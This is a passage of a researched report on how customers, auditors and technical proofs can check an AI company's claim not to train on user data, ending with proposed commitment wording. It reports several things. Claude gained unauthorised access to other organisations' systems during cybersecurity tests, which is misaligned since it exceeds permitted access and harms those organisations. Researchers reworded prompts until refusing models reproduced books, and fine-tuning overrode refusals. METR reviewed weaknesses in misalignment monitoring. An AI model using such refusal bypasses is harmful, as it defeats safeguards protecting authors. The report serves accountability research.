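Suppose a customer thinks it equally likely that a company did or didn't train on the memo. The customer's test catches 30% of real cases and never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 such companies, 50 trained on the memo, and the test catches 15 of them. The other 35 pass, along with the 50 that didn't train on it, so 35 of the 85 companies that pass did train on the memo. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a company trained on it only from 50% to about 41%.

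An outsider might start with a 50% estimate of the chance that a model was trained on certain data, then run a test that finds no sign of it. With the 3.8% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate that Banaei and colleagues found, the estimate would fall only to about 49%. To bring it down to 5%, a test without false alarms would have to catch about 95% of real cases.

Repeating the test helps if the failures are independent. Five negative results from independent tests, each with a 30% detection rate, would reduce the suspicion to about 14%. But if all five tests fail because the company filtered the canaries out, or because the test is too weak for that model, the last four results add almost no evidence.

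The customer could find out how strong the test is by planting canaries in two accounts, one that allows training and one that doesn't. If only the first account's canaries show up in a later model, that is good evidence that the company respects the setting. If none show up, the customer has learned very little. The first account would need many canaries, because companies don't promise to train on every chat they are allowed to use.

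### Extracting long passages

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, a tester hardly needs statistics to conclude that the passage was in its training data. The passage must not be in the prompt, and it must be less predictable than, say, a list of numbers in order. If each word had just one plausible alternative, a 100-word passage would have about 10³⁰ possible versions, and the chance of producing the right one by luck would be negligible even after thousands of attempts.

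Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In response to the plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 produced 70.3%.

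Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the original request, so the researchers sent slightly altered versions of it until one worked. Claude complied after 258 versions and reproduced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 versions and stopped after the first chapter, having reproduced 4.0% of the book. The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies.

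These results prove that the models were trained on the passages, but not where the companies got them. They are also a poor guide to whether a customer's memo could be recovered from a model trained on it. The researchers mostly chose famous books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and even then most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the training texts that their membership test had correctly identified. They estimated that a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts.

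A model's refusal to reproduce a text doesn't show that the text is missing from its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages by more than 30 unrelated authors, some over 460 words long. Murakami's novels don't contain those passages, so the models must have learned them in earlier training.

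### Hidden probabilities and output filters

Companies can weaken all these tests without changing what they train on. Ahmed and colleagues note that commercial interfaces typically don't show the probabilities a model calculates. Without those probabilities, a customer can't compute the loss on a memo or rank 1,000 random strings.

A partial substitute is to ask the chatbot which of 20 identifiers the tester planted in an article. If the tester chose the planted identifier at random and the model never trained on it, the model will pick it at most one time in 20 on average, so the maximum false alarm rate is known. But a chatbot may be unable to identify the planted string if training raised its probability only slightly.

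Output filters block or cut off answers that match protected text, and Ahmed and colleagues kept each answer short partly to avoid them. Filters serve a legitimate purpose by stopping a chatbot from handing out copyrighted books, but they also hide evidence of training. Hidden probabilities and filters make a test miss more real cases, but they don't make false accusations more likely. A positive result from a canary therefore remains strong evidence, while a negative one becomes even weaker.

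### Was it retrieval or training?

A chatbot with search switched on could find the magazine's page and repeat the planted string, even if the company had never trained on it. Every test described so far therefore has to rule out retrieval. The researcher whose conjecture reappeared could start by switching off memory and search.

| Check | If the text came from retrieval | If it came from the weights |
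|---|---|---|
| Switch off web search, chat search and memory | It should disappear | It can remain |
| Use a new account that has never held the memo | It can remain only if the text is online or in another shared source | It can remain |
| Take the page offline or block the company's crawlers | It should disappear once stored copies expire | It can remain |
| Ask within hours of first publishing the text | It can appear | It can't have come through pretraining |

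A chatbot's answers vary, so each check must be repeated many times. If a string appears in 40 of 50 answers with search on and in none of 50 with search off, retrieval is the likely source.

The last two checks are more useful to someone who doesn't trust the company, because they depend on things the website controls rather than on the company's own settings. With an open model, a tester can avoid the problem altogether by running it on a computer with no internet connection.

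### Server logs and decoy pages

Website owners can also test retrieval directly, because a company has to fetch a page, or get it from someone who did, before a model can answer from it. A server log records each request for a page, including the network address it came from and the name the visiting program gives, which can be false.

Cloudflare tested Perplexity, an AI search company, by setting up websites whose robots.txt files prohibited all automated access. Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It reported that Perplexity then used a program that imitated an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of secretly crawling sites despite explicit blocks*, the disguised crawler also switched between networks, and Cloudflare saw such activity on tens of thousands of sites. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped.

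Perplexity replied that the traffic came from an outside browser service and that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed it to Perplexity. A log alone can't settle that dispute, because anyone can imitate Chrome. Cloudflare's better evidence was that Perplexity could give only vague answers about the sites when Cloudflare blocked the disguised crawler too. This suggests that Perplexity's answers relied on the crawler's requests, whoever operated the browser.

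Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025. Relying on its logs, Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. Such logs can show that a company collected pages, but not whether it trained on them, used them to answer questions or threw them away.

Reddit created a test post as a decoy for the case it filed against Perplexity in October 2025. Only Google's search engine could crawl the post, yet Perplexity's answers contained it within hours, according to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly using its content*. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) compared the post to the marked bills police use to trace robbers. It also alleged that three other companies had scraped almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks. Bloomberg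 Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reports Reddit's claim that Perplexity bought data from at least one of them.

If Reddit's account is right, the decoy is strong evidence that text from Google's results reached Perplexity. Reddit's logs couldn't provide that evidence, because they would show only Google's visit. The text reached Perplexity too quickly to have come through pretraining. The decoy doesn't identify who did the scraping.

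Built In's *Reddit Isn’t Just Suing Perplexity* reports that Perplexity, after receiving a legal demand in May 2024, had already denied scraping Reddit and said it honoured robots.txt. Reddit says its content then appeared in Perplexity's results forty times as often. After the lawsuit, PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* quoted the company as saying it "does not train AI models on content. Never has." That could be true without contradicting the decoy, which concerned retrieval rather than training.

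Crawler logs can't help a customer who pastes a memo into a chatbot, because the company already has the text. But the customer could include a link in the memo to a web page that nobody else knows about, and a visit to that page would show that someone or something had opened the link. The visitor could be a human reviewer, a safety scanner or the chatbot itself fetching the page to answer the question, and the customer might not be able to tell which from the log.

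## What can auditors and technical proofs establish from inside the company?

An auditor inside the company can confirm that a document was used in training more easily than a customer with a canary can, because she can search the training datasets directly. Finding the researcher's memo in a dataset that the company used to train a model would establish that the company trained on it, but if she doesn't find it, she knows only that it isn't in the datasets she searched.

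"We did not train on the memo" is a claim about every training run since the company received the memo. Suppose there were 400 runs and the auditor gets perfect records of 399. The company could still have trained on the memo in the other run. So she needs a complete list of runs as well as the records of each one.

Even an honest company may overlook some of its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic found the missing set in August because it was assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It had already disclosed three incidents,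 so it probably wasn't hiding the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### Records, permissions and people

An auditor could draw on several kinds of evidence, each of which could miss the memo in its own way.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it could miss the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage, a record of where each dataset came from and what the company made from it | Whether the memo, or text written from it, reached a training dataset | Someone copied the memo without recording it |
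| Run manifest, a list of the code, starting weights, datasets and settings for one run | What the run was meant to train on | The run has no manifest, or someone changed the dataset after writing it |
| Dataset fingerprint fixed before training | Whether the auditor is reading the same dataset the company fixed | The company trained on something else as well |
| Access logs | Which people and programs opened the memo, and when | They opened a copy in a place with no log |
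| Permissions | Which people and programs could have opened it | The permissions were different last month |
| Interviews | Runs and shortcuts that nobody recorded | Employees don't know, forget or lie |

Permissions are especially useful for checking a negative claim. If the software that assembles training data has never been able to open the storage that holds business customers' chats, the auditor can examine that one barrier instead of 400 runs. She would need the history of the permissions and would have to look for ways around the barrier, such as a thumbs-down click that copies a conversation into a separate feedback store.

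A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A company can therefore publish a dataset's fingerprint before training, keep the data secret, and later show an auditor that it hasn't swapped the dataset.

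Fingerprints can also prove that a document is absent from a collection. The company fingerprints every document, sorts the results, and repeatedly combines them in pairs until one value is left, which it publishes. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the memo's fingerprint begins 7c3f, the company can reveal two neighbouring entries, one beginning 7c3e and the next 7c41. The auditor has to check that the list is sorted. If it is, the memo's fingerprint would have to lie between those two entries, so the memo isn't in the collection. For a billion documents, she needs only about 30 further fingerprints per entry to confirm that it was included in the published value.

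But this proves only that there is no exact copy of the memo. If an engineer had removed one comma, the memo would have a different fingerprint, elsewhere in the list. The twenty questions and answers that a model might write from the memo would also have their own fingerprints. To find those, the auditor would have to rely on data lineage or search the text itself.

### Could a hidden training run be too expensive to hide?

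Training uses a lot of computing power, so an auditor might hope to find unlisted runs by accounting for how the company used its chips. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (another name for weights) and D is the number of tokens. Of the six operations for each parameter and token, about two go into predicting the token and about four into working out how to change the weights.

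Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 17 days. A company would struggle to hide a training run of that size from someone who had its chip records and electricity bills.

Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of what pretraining takes. One such chip could do this in about four hours, though in practice several would share the work. If the auditor accounted for 99% of the computing power used in pretraining, the remaining 1% would be enough for 10,000 fine-tuning runs of this size. Training once on the researcher's memo, which is about 2,700 tokens long, would take one chip around four seconds.

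Compute accounting could therefore help to check a promise to pause the pretraining of large models. It can't exclude fine-tuning on a customer's data.

### What certificates cover

AI companies often refer business customers to certificates from outside auditors. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. For a Type 1 report, the auditors assess the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months, often by sampling.

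If one of a company's controls is that only approved staff can open customers' chats, auditors might pick 25 people with access and look for a record of each person's approval. This is decent evidence about whether the company keeps a promise about who has permission to open chats. But the company writes the description of the system being audited, and it may include the service that customers use but leave out the computers where researchers train models. The auditors also have no reason to test a promise about training unless the company has listed a control for it.

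ISO 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. Certifiers check that a company has a management system that includes an AI policy, assessments of risks and impacts, people responsible for them, and procedures such as recording where data came from. They certify that system, not a model or a dataset. An engineer at a certified company could still skip a good procedure for approving training data.

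Neither certificate requires anyone to list all the company's training runs or search for a customer's text. But a SOC 2 audit could establish more than it usually does, because the company chooses many of the controls. The company could add a control such as "training software cannot read business customers' storage" and have the auditors test it for a year.

### How much should an auditor see?

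*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

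An auditor at a lower level could report that the memo isn't in the datasets the company showed her. She would need something close to the highest level to report that there are no other datasets, unless she could show that the memo never got past a barrier.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and staff interviews, in proportion to the level of the audit. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on site, or an AI system could summarise them. Under the proposal, findings would also lapse when their assumptions stop being true. This matters for promises about training, because an audit of every run up to the end of October would not cover a run that started in November.

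Some companies have since given evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the six team members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. The comparison with the risk assessment team makes "employee-like" much clearer because it identifies which employees are the standard.

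Anthropic said it can't publish all the relevant information itself because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A claim that a company has not done a certain kind of training depends on those records, so the public would have to accept the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the records.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators. The agreements could fulfill the accord and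 still fall short of Altman's pledge, because "partner with" doesn't specify a level of access.

One of Apollo's tasks is to assess a negative claim, "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. Six people will work on the project for four months. For the first stage, OpenAI will give them "selected" models and checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training), "relevant" training data, and records of interventions in training. If OpenAI does the selecting, Apollo could reach a sound conclusion about everything it received and still miss a training run that incentivized subversion. METR's first assessment has a narrower but clearer scope, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

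Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but it also restricts the kind of evidence most likely to reveal an unrecorded run. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

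Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR reviewed the argument in October, before its team had employee-like access.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

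METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The public version of the report left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would have been too reassured. METR could still tell readers that the examples pointed to weaker monitoring, without showing them the examples.

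METR tested Anthropic's argument in this review but did not check the records behind it. If Anthropic's staff had forgotten to mention a training run in the internal report, METR would have been unlikely to notice. METR had more information for some of its earlier reviews. For METR (2026), a March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

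METR had much deeper access for two documents it published on 5 November about AI's role in speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and the private risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with this evidence, METR could not say definitely whether they had crossed it.

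The public saw little of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It saw far more evidence in November than in October, when it had seen one report and nothing was redacted.

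METR's partial remedy is to state whether the missing evidence matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views, which would also help them tell good evaluators from friendly ones. She considers companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove" cleanly.

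Her argument applies less strongly to a promise about a customer's memo. Judging whether a model is misaligned is a hard scientific problem, so readers have good reason to want the evidence. An auditor can simply look up whether a document is in a dataset. Readers would have to trust that the auditor looked in the right places and reported honestly, but they wouldn't need to rely on the auditor's theory of how AI systems behave.

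### Proving which data produced a model

Technical proofs are meant to reduce the need for trust. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights.

In one approach, the developer commits to a random seed before training. The seed is a number that determines the "random" choices, such as the order of the data, so the developer can't pick a convenient order afterwards. The developer later hands over the data, code and checkpoints, so the verifier can retrain from one checkpoint to the next and see whether she gets nearly the same weights.

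An auditor can also check a developer's list of training documents by looking for temporary overfitting. A model overfits to text it has just processed, giving that text an unusually high probability until the effect fades with later training. If the developer lists a batch of documents that it never used, the next checkpoint won't show this effect.

The same quirk could help the researcher. Suppose an auditor calculates the memo's loss at five successive checkpoints and gets 3.00, 3.00, 2.80, 2.93 and 2.98. The sudden drop and slow recovery would suggest that the model trained on the memo shortly before the third checkpoint. An outsider who measured only the last value would find almost no sign of this. But the auditor would need checkpoints saved close enough together to catch the drop.

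Proving that the memo played no part is harder. Retraining rarely reproduces a model's weights exactly, partly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so the verifier has to allow a small difference. One memo's effect might fall within that margin. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol doesn't work when the developer doesn't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning. It also lists, as a question for future research, how to prove that a dataset or sample was not used.

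### Zero-knowledge proofs

In Choi and colleagues' approach, the verifier sees the training data, which a company may refuse to show her. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company convince her that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers used in it. The company first publishes a kind of fingerprint of its data and weights, called a commitment. It then generates a proof that her computer can check.

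The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two systems, one by Garg and colleagues and one called Kaizen, that prove a model came from a specified training procedure. A third, ZkAudit, also lets auditors request the result of a calculation they choose. In principle, an auditor could ask whether any document in the committed dataset shares ten consecutive words with the memo and, if none does, get a proof of that. Such a proof is the closest cryptography comes to verifying "we did not train on X", but it covers only the dataset and the model that the company committed to.

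These proofs take a lot of computation because they must cover every step of training. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern chatbot. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

Proofs are more manageable for fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a system that trains only a small part of a model. Proving one step with 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds in one setup and 31.2 seconds in a larger one. A laptop could check the final proof, which was about 4 megabytes, in under 0.2 seconds. At 16.8 seconds a step, a run on 10 million tokens would need about 23 hours of proving, though a 100-billion-parameter model might well be slower. At the same rate, a run on 10 trillion tokens would need about 2,600 years on one machine.

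It is plausibly practical for a company to prove what it did in a declared fine-tuning run, but the customer is more worried about undeclared runs.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a finished model's test score, which avoids the work of proving its training. The auditor chooses the kind of test, the company commits to its weights, and the auditor then reveals the test texts, so the company can't prepare the model for them. With texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times cover the model's main operations and may not cover a complete proof.

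The score doesn't show what data the model was trained on. But Liang and colleagues point out that an auditor could ask for the model's loss on a single text to help judge whether it had memorised that text. This would avoid the problem of hidden probabilities, which hampers outside tests. A magazine with 1,000 candidate strings, one of them planted as a canary, could obtain a proven loss for each. Even with a separate proof for every string, this would take about 36 hours at the speed of the 13-billion-weight model. A high rank for the planted string would be strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but a low rank would be as inconclusive as it is for outsiders.

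### Attestation

Attestation relies on hardware instead of mathematics. When a server starts, a secure chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. The user's device checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software, and encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

Apple announced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and to block access by its own administrators. It publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and records each version in a public log, and iPhones won't send requests to a server whose software isn't in the log. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in 2025. It runs Gemini models in isolated environments on Google's own chips and also uses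 attestation to check the servers.

The log makes it hard for Apple to give one targeted user special software, because researchers could find that version too. But the software could still contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. Apple also designs the chips that sign the statements, so a user who distrusted Apple completely would have little reason to trust the signature. Physical access is another weakness. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, university researchers attached cheap equipment to servers' memory and extracted attestation keys from Intel's secure hardware and other secret keys from programs protected by AMD's. A company that runs its own data centre has the physical access such an attack needs.

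| Method | The exact claim it can prove | What someone must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Training on this data produced these weights, within a small margin | The margin hides no extra data, and the company's product uses these weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | This procedure, applied to the committed dataset, produced the committed weights | The company's product uses these weights, and no other run used the memo |
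| zkLLMPoT | The committed weights get this score on texts chosen afterwards | The company's product uses these weights, and the score is a good sign of what the customer wants to know |
| Attestation | A genuine secure chip reported that the server started this exact software | The chip's maker, the software, and the physical security of the server |

A company could also use attestation during training, with a chip signing a statement of which code and dataset produced a model. This would take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Like that proof, it would not rule out other training runs, because the company could do one on a machine without attestation.

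Attestation is more useful for a negative claim when the company applies it where the memo arrives. If only an attested server can decrypt the memo, and the server's software can neither store the text nor send it anywhere except back to the user, no later training run can include it. The auditor then needs to examine one program and the hardware it runs on, rather than a list of training runs. However, the company can no longer do anything that requires a readable copy, including saving chats, human review and searching for misuse across many requests, unless it builds each of these into the attested software.

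## How would a checkable commitment be worded?

A real scientist was recently in much the same position as the researcher with the memo. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. The group had not published its findings but had shared unpublished work with Claude.

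The system Anthropic calls ART consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Its layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what ART does. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one task, to find new systems with this type of enzyme in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent noticed the repeats "by eye" while reading raw DNA.

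Mestre, whose group first came across the enzymes in 2022, told The New York Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's answer that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". The company also said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that the biologists on its molecular biology team have no access to them.

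By October, Mestre thought copying was not the most likely explanation. He still called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his group's, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which draws on his interview with CNN. He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he couldn't prove that it had. He found it more plausible that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. In an interview carried by the Turkish newspaper Sabah, he pointed out that the brief was narrow and that experts had prepared the dataset (*Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası*, 2026).

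Other biologists may have known about the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". No public evidence shows that anything from Mestre's group reached the model or Anthropic's biologists.

### What the two denials leave open

If both of Anthropic's denials are true in their ordinary sense, they answer most of Mestre's original concern. An outsider would still need to ask several questions to check them, and each may have an innocent answer.

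- Which models? "Claude" is the name of a whole family. The statement could cover every Claude model, or only Mythos 5, which ran the search. It could also include or leave out the models that generated or graded Mythos 5's training data.
- Which accounts? Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on chats unless the user opts out, so "any user transcripts" is a surprisingly broad denial. Perhaps Anthropic never used that permission for this model, or perhaps it meant something narrower. Recul reports that Mestre kept drafts on a "private Claude account", which doesn't reveal the plan or its training setting.
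- What about derived data? A summary of a chat, or a score for one, is not obviously a transcript. Nor is a file that Claude opened elsewhere, and Mestre says Claude could reach his group's Google Drive and Slack messages.
- Who else had access? The denial covers the molecular biology team. It doesn't mention other employees, contractors or the agents themselves.
- When? The team has no access now, but the search took place earlier, and Anthropic formed the group in the spring.

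In science, it is especially easy to mistake which type of account a commitment covers. Anthropic offers Claude Science, its research product, on two consumer plans (Pro and Max) and two business plans (Team and Enterprise). Rosetrees (2026), a British medical research charity, repeated Anthropic's promise not to train on customers' data by default "under commercial agreements" in its description of the product, then listed the prices of all four plans. A scientist with a Pro subscription could easily think the promise covered her.

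A chat could also reach a training dataset as a web page. *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) reported in July that many Claude chats were appearing in Google's search results, perhaps without users realising the chats were public. Nothing connects this to Mestre. But if a company crawled such a page and trained on it, people could disagree about whether it had trained on a user transcript.

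It also matters who counts as part of the biology team. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "a single team working on everything from training Claude in biology" to running experiments. If some members choose training data, the denial should say whether it covers datasets made from chats as well as the chats themselves. Anthropic also lets some outsiders learn from conversations indirectly. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three outside research groups that designed studies of Claude's users. Anthropic collected the data and gave them only aggregates, which are very unlikely to contain anyone's unpublished enzyme. Still, a careful denial would describe what those groups received, which the phrase "access to transcripts" doesn't cover.

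### Three definitions

A company could close most of these gaps by defining "we" and "your content" before turning to the verbs. "We" would mean the company, its affiliates and its contractors. "Your content" would mean whatever the customer sends, whatever the system returns, any file the system fetches from a connected service, and anything a person or program makes from these, such as a summary, a score or an exam question.

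Removing a customer's name can leave all of their ideas in the data. In *Contracting for AI Model Training*, the law firm Venable suggests that contracts set more specific requirements for de-identified and aggregated data. One such requirement would exempt a statistic only if every figure in it combined data from at least 1,000 customers. The company could then learn that its chatbot often drops caveats, but could not treat one scientist's conjecture as an "insight". The threshold of 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary, but an auditor can check whether a figure meets it.

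The verbs could then read:

- Train: "We train on your content when it is part of the data in any calculation that changes a model's weights."
- Use: "We use your content when we keep it, give it to a program or show it to a person, for any purpose."
- Access: "A person has access to your content when they could obtain it in readable form, whether or not they do."

These definitions count testing as use, not training. The EU's AI Act also separates testing from training, while California's disclosure law counts testing as training. Only people can have access under these definitions, so software that processes a memo uses it without having access to it. The commitment itself would then set limits on each activity.

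| | Train | Use | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | We will not train on your content | We will use your content only for the purposes listed here | We will give access only to people in the roles listed here |
| Object | Any model, including classifiers and reward models | Every copy of your content | Readable text, and any key that would unlock it |
| Exceptions | A private model you order; classifiers that only give scores, trained on content that a reviewer has confirmed as misuse | Answering you; scanning for misuse; help you request; legal demands; the training allowed in the previous column | Reviewers of flagged content; support staff you invite; lawyers handling a legal demand |
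| Period | From receipt, with no end date | Until 30 days after you delete it; longer only for a legal demand or confirmed misuse | As long as any copy exists |
| Evidence | A complete list of training runs and their data; the history of which programs could open customers' storage | A log of each program that opened the content, and why | The history of permissions; a log of each time a person opened the content |

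The exception for private models follows Venable's distinction that training a copy of a model that only one customer uses is much less likely to reveal the customer's data to others than training a shared model.

The commitment would also name an auditor to check all three kinds of evidence every year and publish a verdict. The customer would get a list of every file the system had opened in a connected service. Mestre asked for something similar when he told Sabah's readers that researchers need clear retention policies, explicit consent, a firm separation between data processed to answer questions and data used in training, and an auditable way to control which connected services an agent can reach.

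### Eight cases

The table applies these definitions to the researcher's memo and compares the result with the bare promise "We do not train on your data."

| What the company does | Which verbs apply? | Does the detailed commitment allow it? | Does the bare promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the memo to answer the researcher's later question | Use | Yes | Yes |
| Scans the memo with a safety classifier | Use | Yes | Yes |
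| Retrains the classifier on the memo after flagging it by mistake | Train, use | No | Unclear |
| Compares three candidate chatbots on the memo | Use | No | Probably |
| Has a model write twenty questions and answers from the memo, then distils them into a new model | Train, use | No | Unclear |
| Keeps the memo because a court has ordered a legal hold | Use | Yes, but only for the court case | Yes |
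| Has an approved reviewer read the memo after a flag | Use, access | Yes, with an entry in the log | Yes |
| Leaves a database administrator able to open the memo, though she never does | Access | No | Yes |

The system may retrieve the memo only because the researcher asked the question. If it retrieved the memo to answer a stranger, the company would break its promise about use, even though no weights had changed. A promise only about training would allow this.

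The commitment requires the engineers to ask the epidemiologist before they retrain the classifier on the memo. Harmless memos like this one would teach a biological weapons filter to be more accurate, but some people would refuse or never answer, so the filter would improve more slowly.

A legal hold is a court's or lawyer's instruction to preserve material that may be evidence. It overrides the 30-day limit, whatever the commitment says. But the company can promise to keep the preserved copy apart from its other data, use it only for the legal matter, and tell the researcher about the hold unless the court forbids it. Without these promises, an engineer who needs test documents two years later might use a memo that was preserved for a lawsuit.

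Distillation is harder to cover if the researcher allowed training at first and then changed her mind. Suppose the company trained a model on the memo while she still allowed it. If "anything a program makes from these" included every later answer from that model, one customer's opt-out would stop the company from ever distilling the model again. A workable definition would count an answer as derived from the memo only if the memo was in the model's input when it wrote the answer. The company could also tell the researcher which later models it trained on the first model's outputs, so that she would know where the memo might have had an influence, even though she couldn't undo it.

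The database administrator is the strictest case, because the company would break its promise even if nobody read the memo. It could avoid this by encrypting the memo with a key she can't obtain. A company that isn't ready to do this could add administrators to the list of people with access, so customers would at least know about them.

### Rewriting the two denials

If the facts support it, Anthropic could replace its denial about training with this:

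"No training run for Claude Mythos 5, or for any model that supplied its starting weights, training examples or scores, used content from the accounts that Mestre's group has listed. This covers consumer and business accounts, and every run completed before the search began."

This wording uses "content" as defined above, so it includes summaries and files from connected services. It is narrower than a denial about "any user transcripts", but more useful. If Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 on chats from consumers who allowed it, the original statement would be false, but this one could still be true and would answer Mestre.

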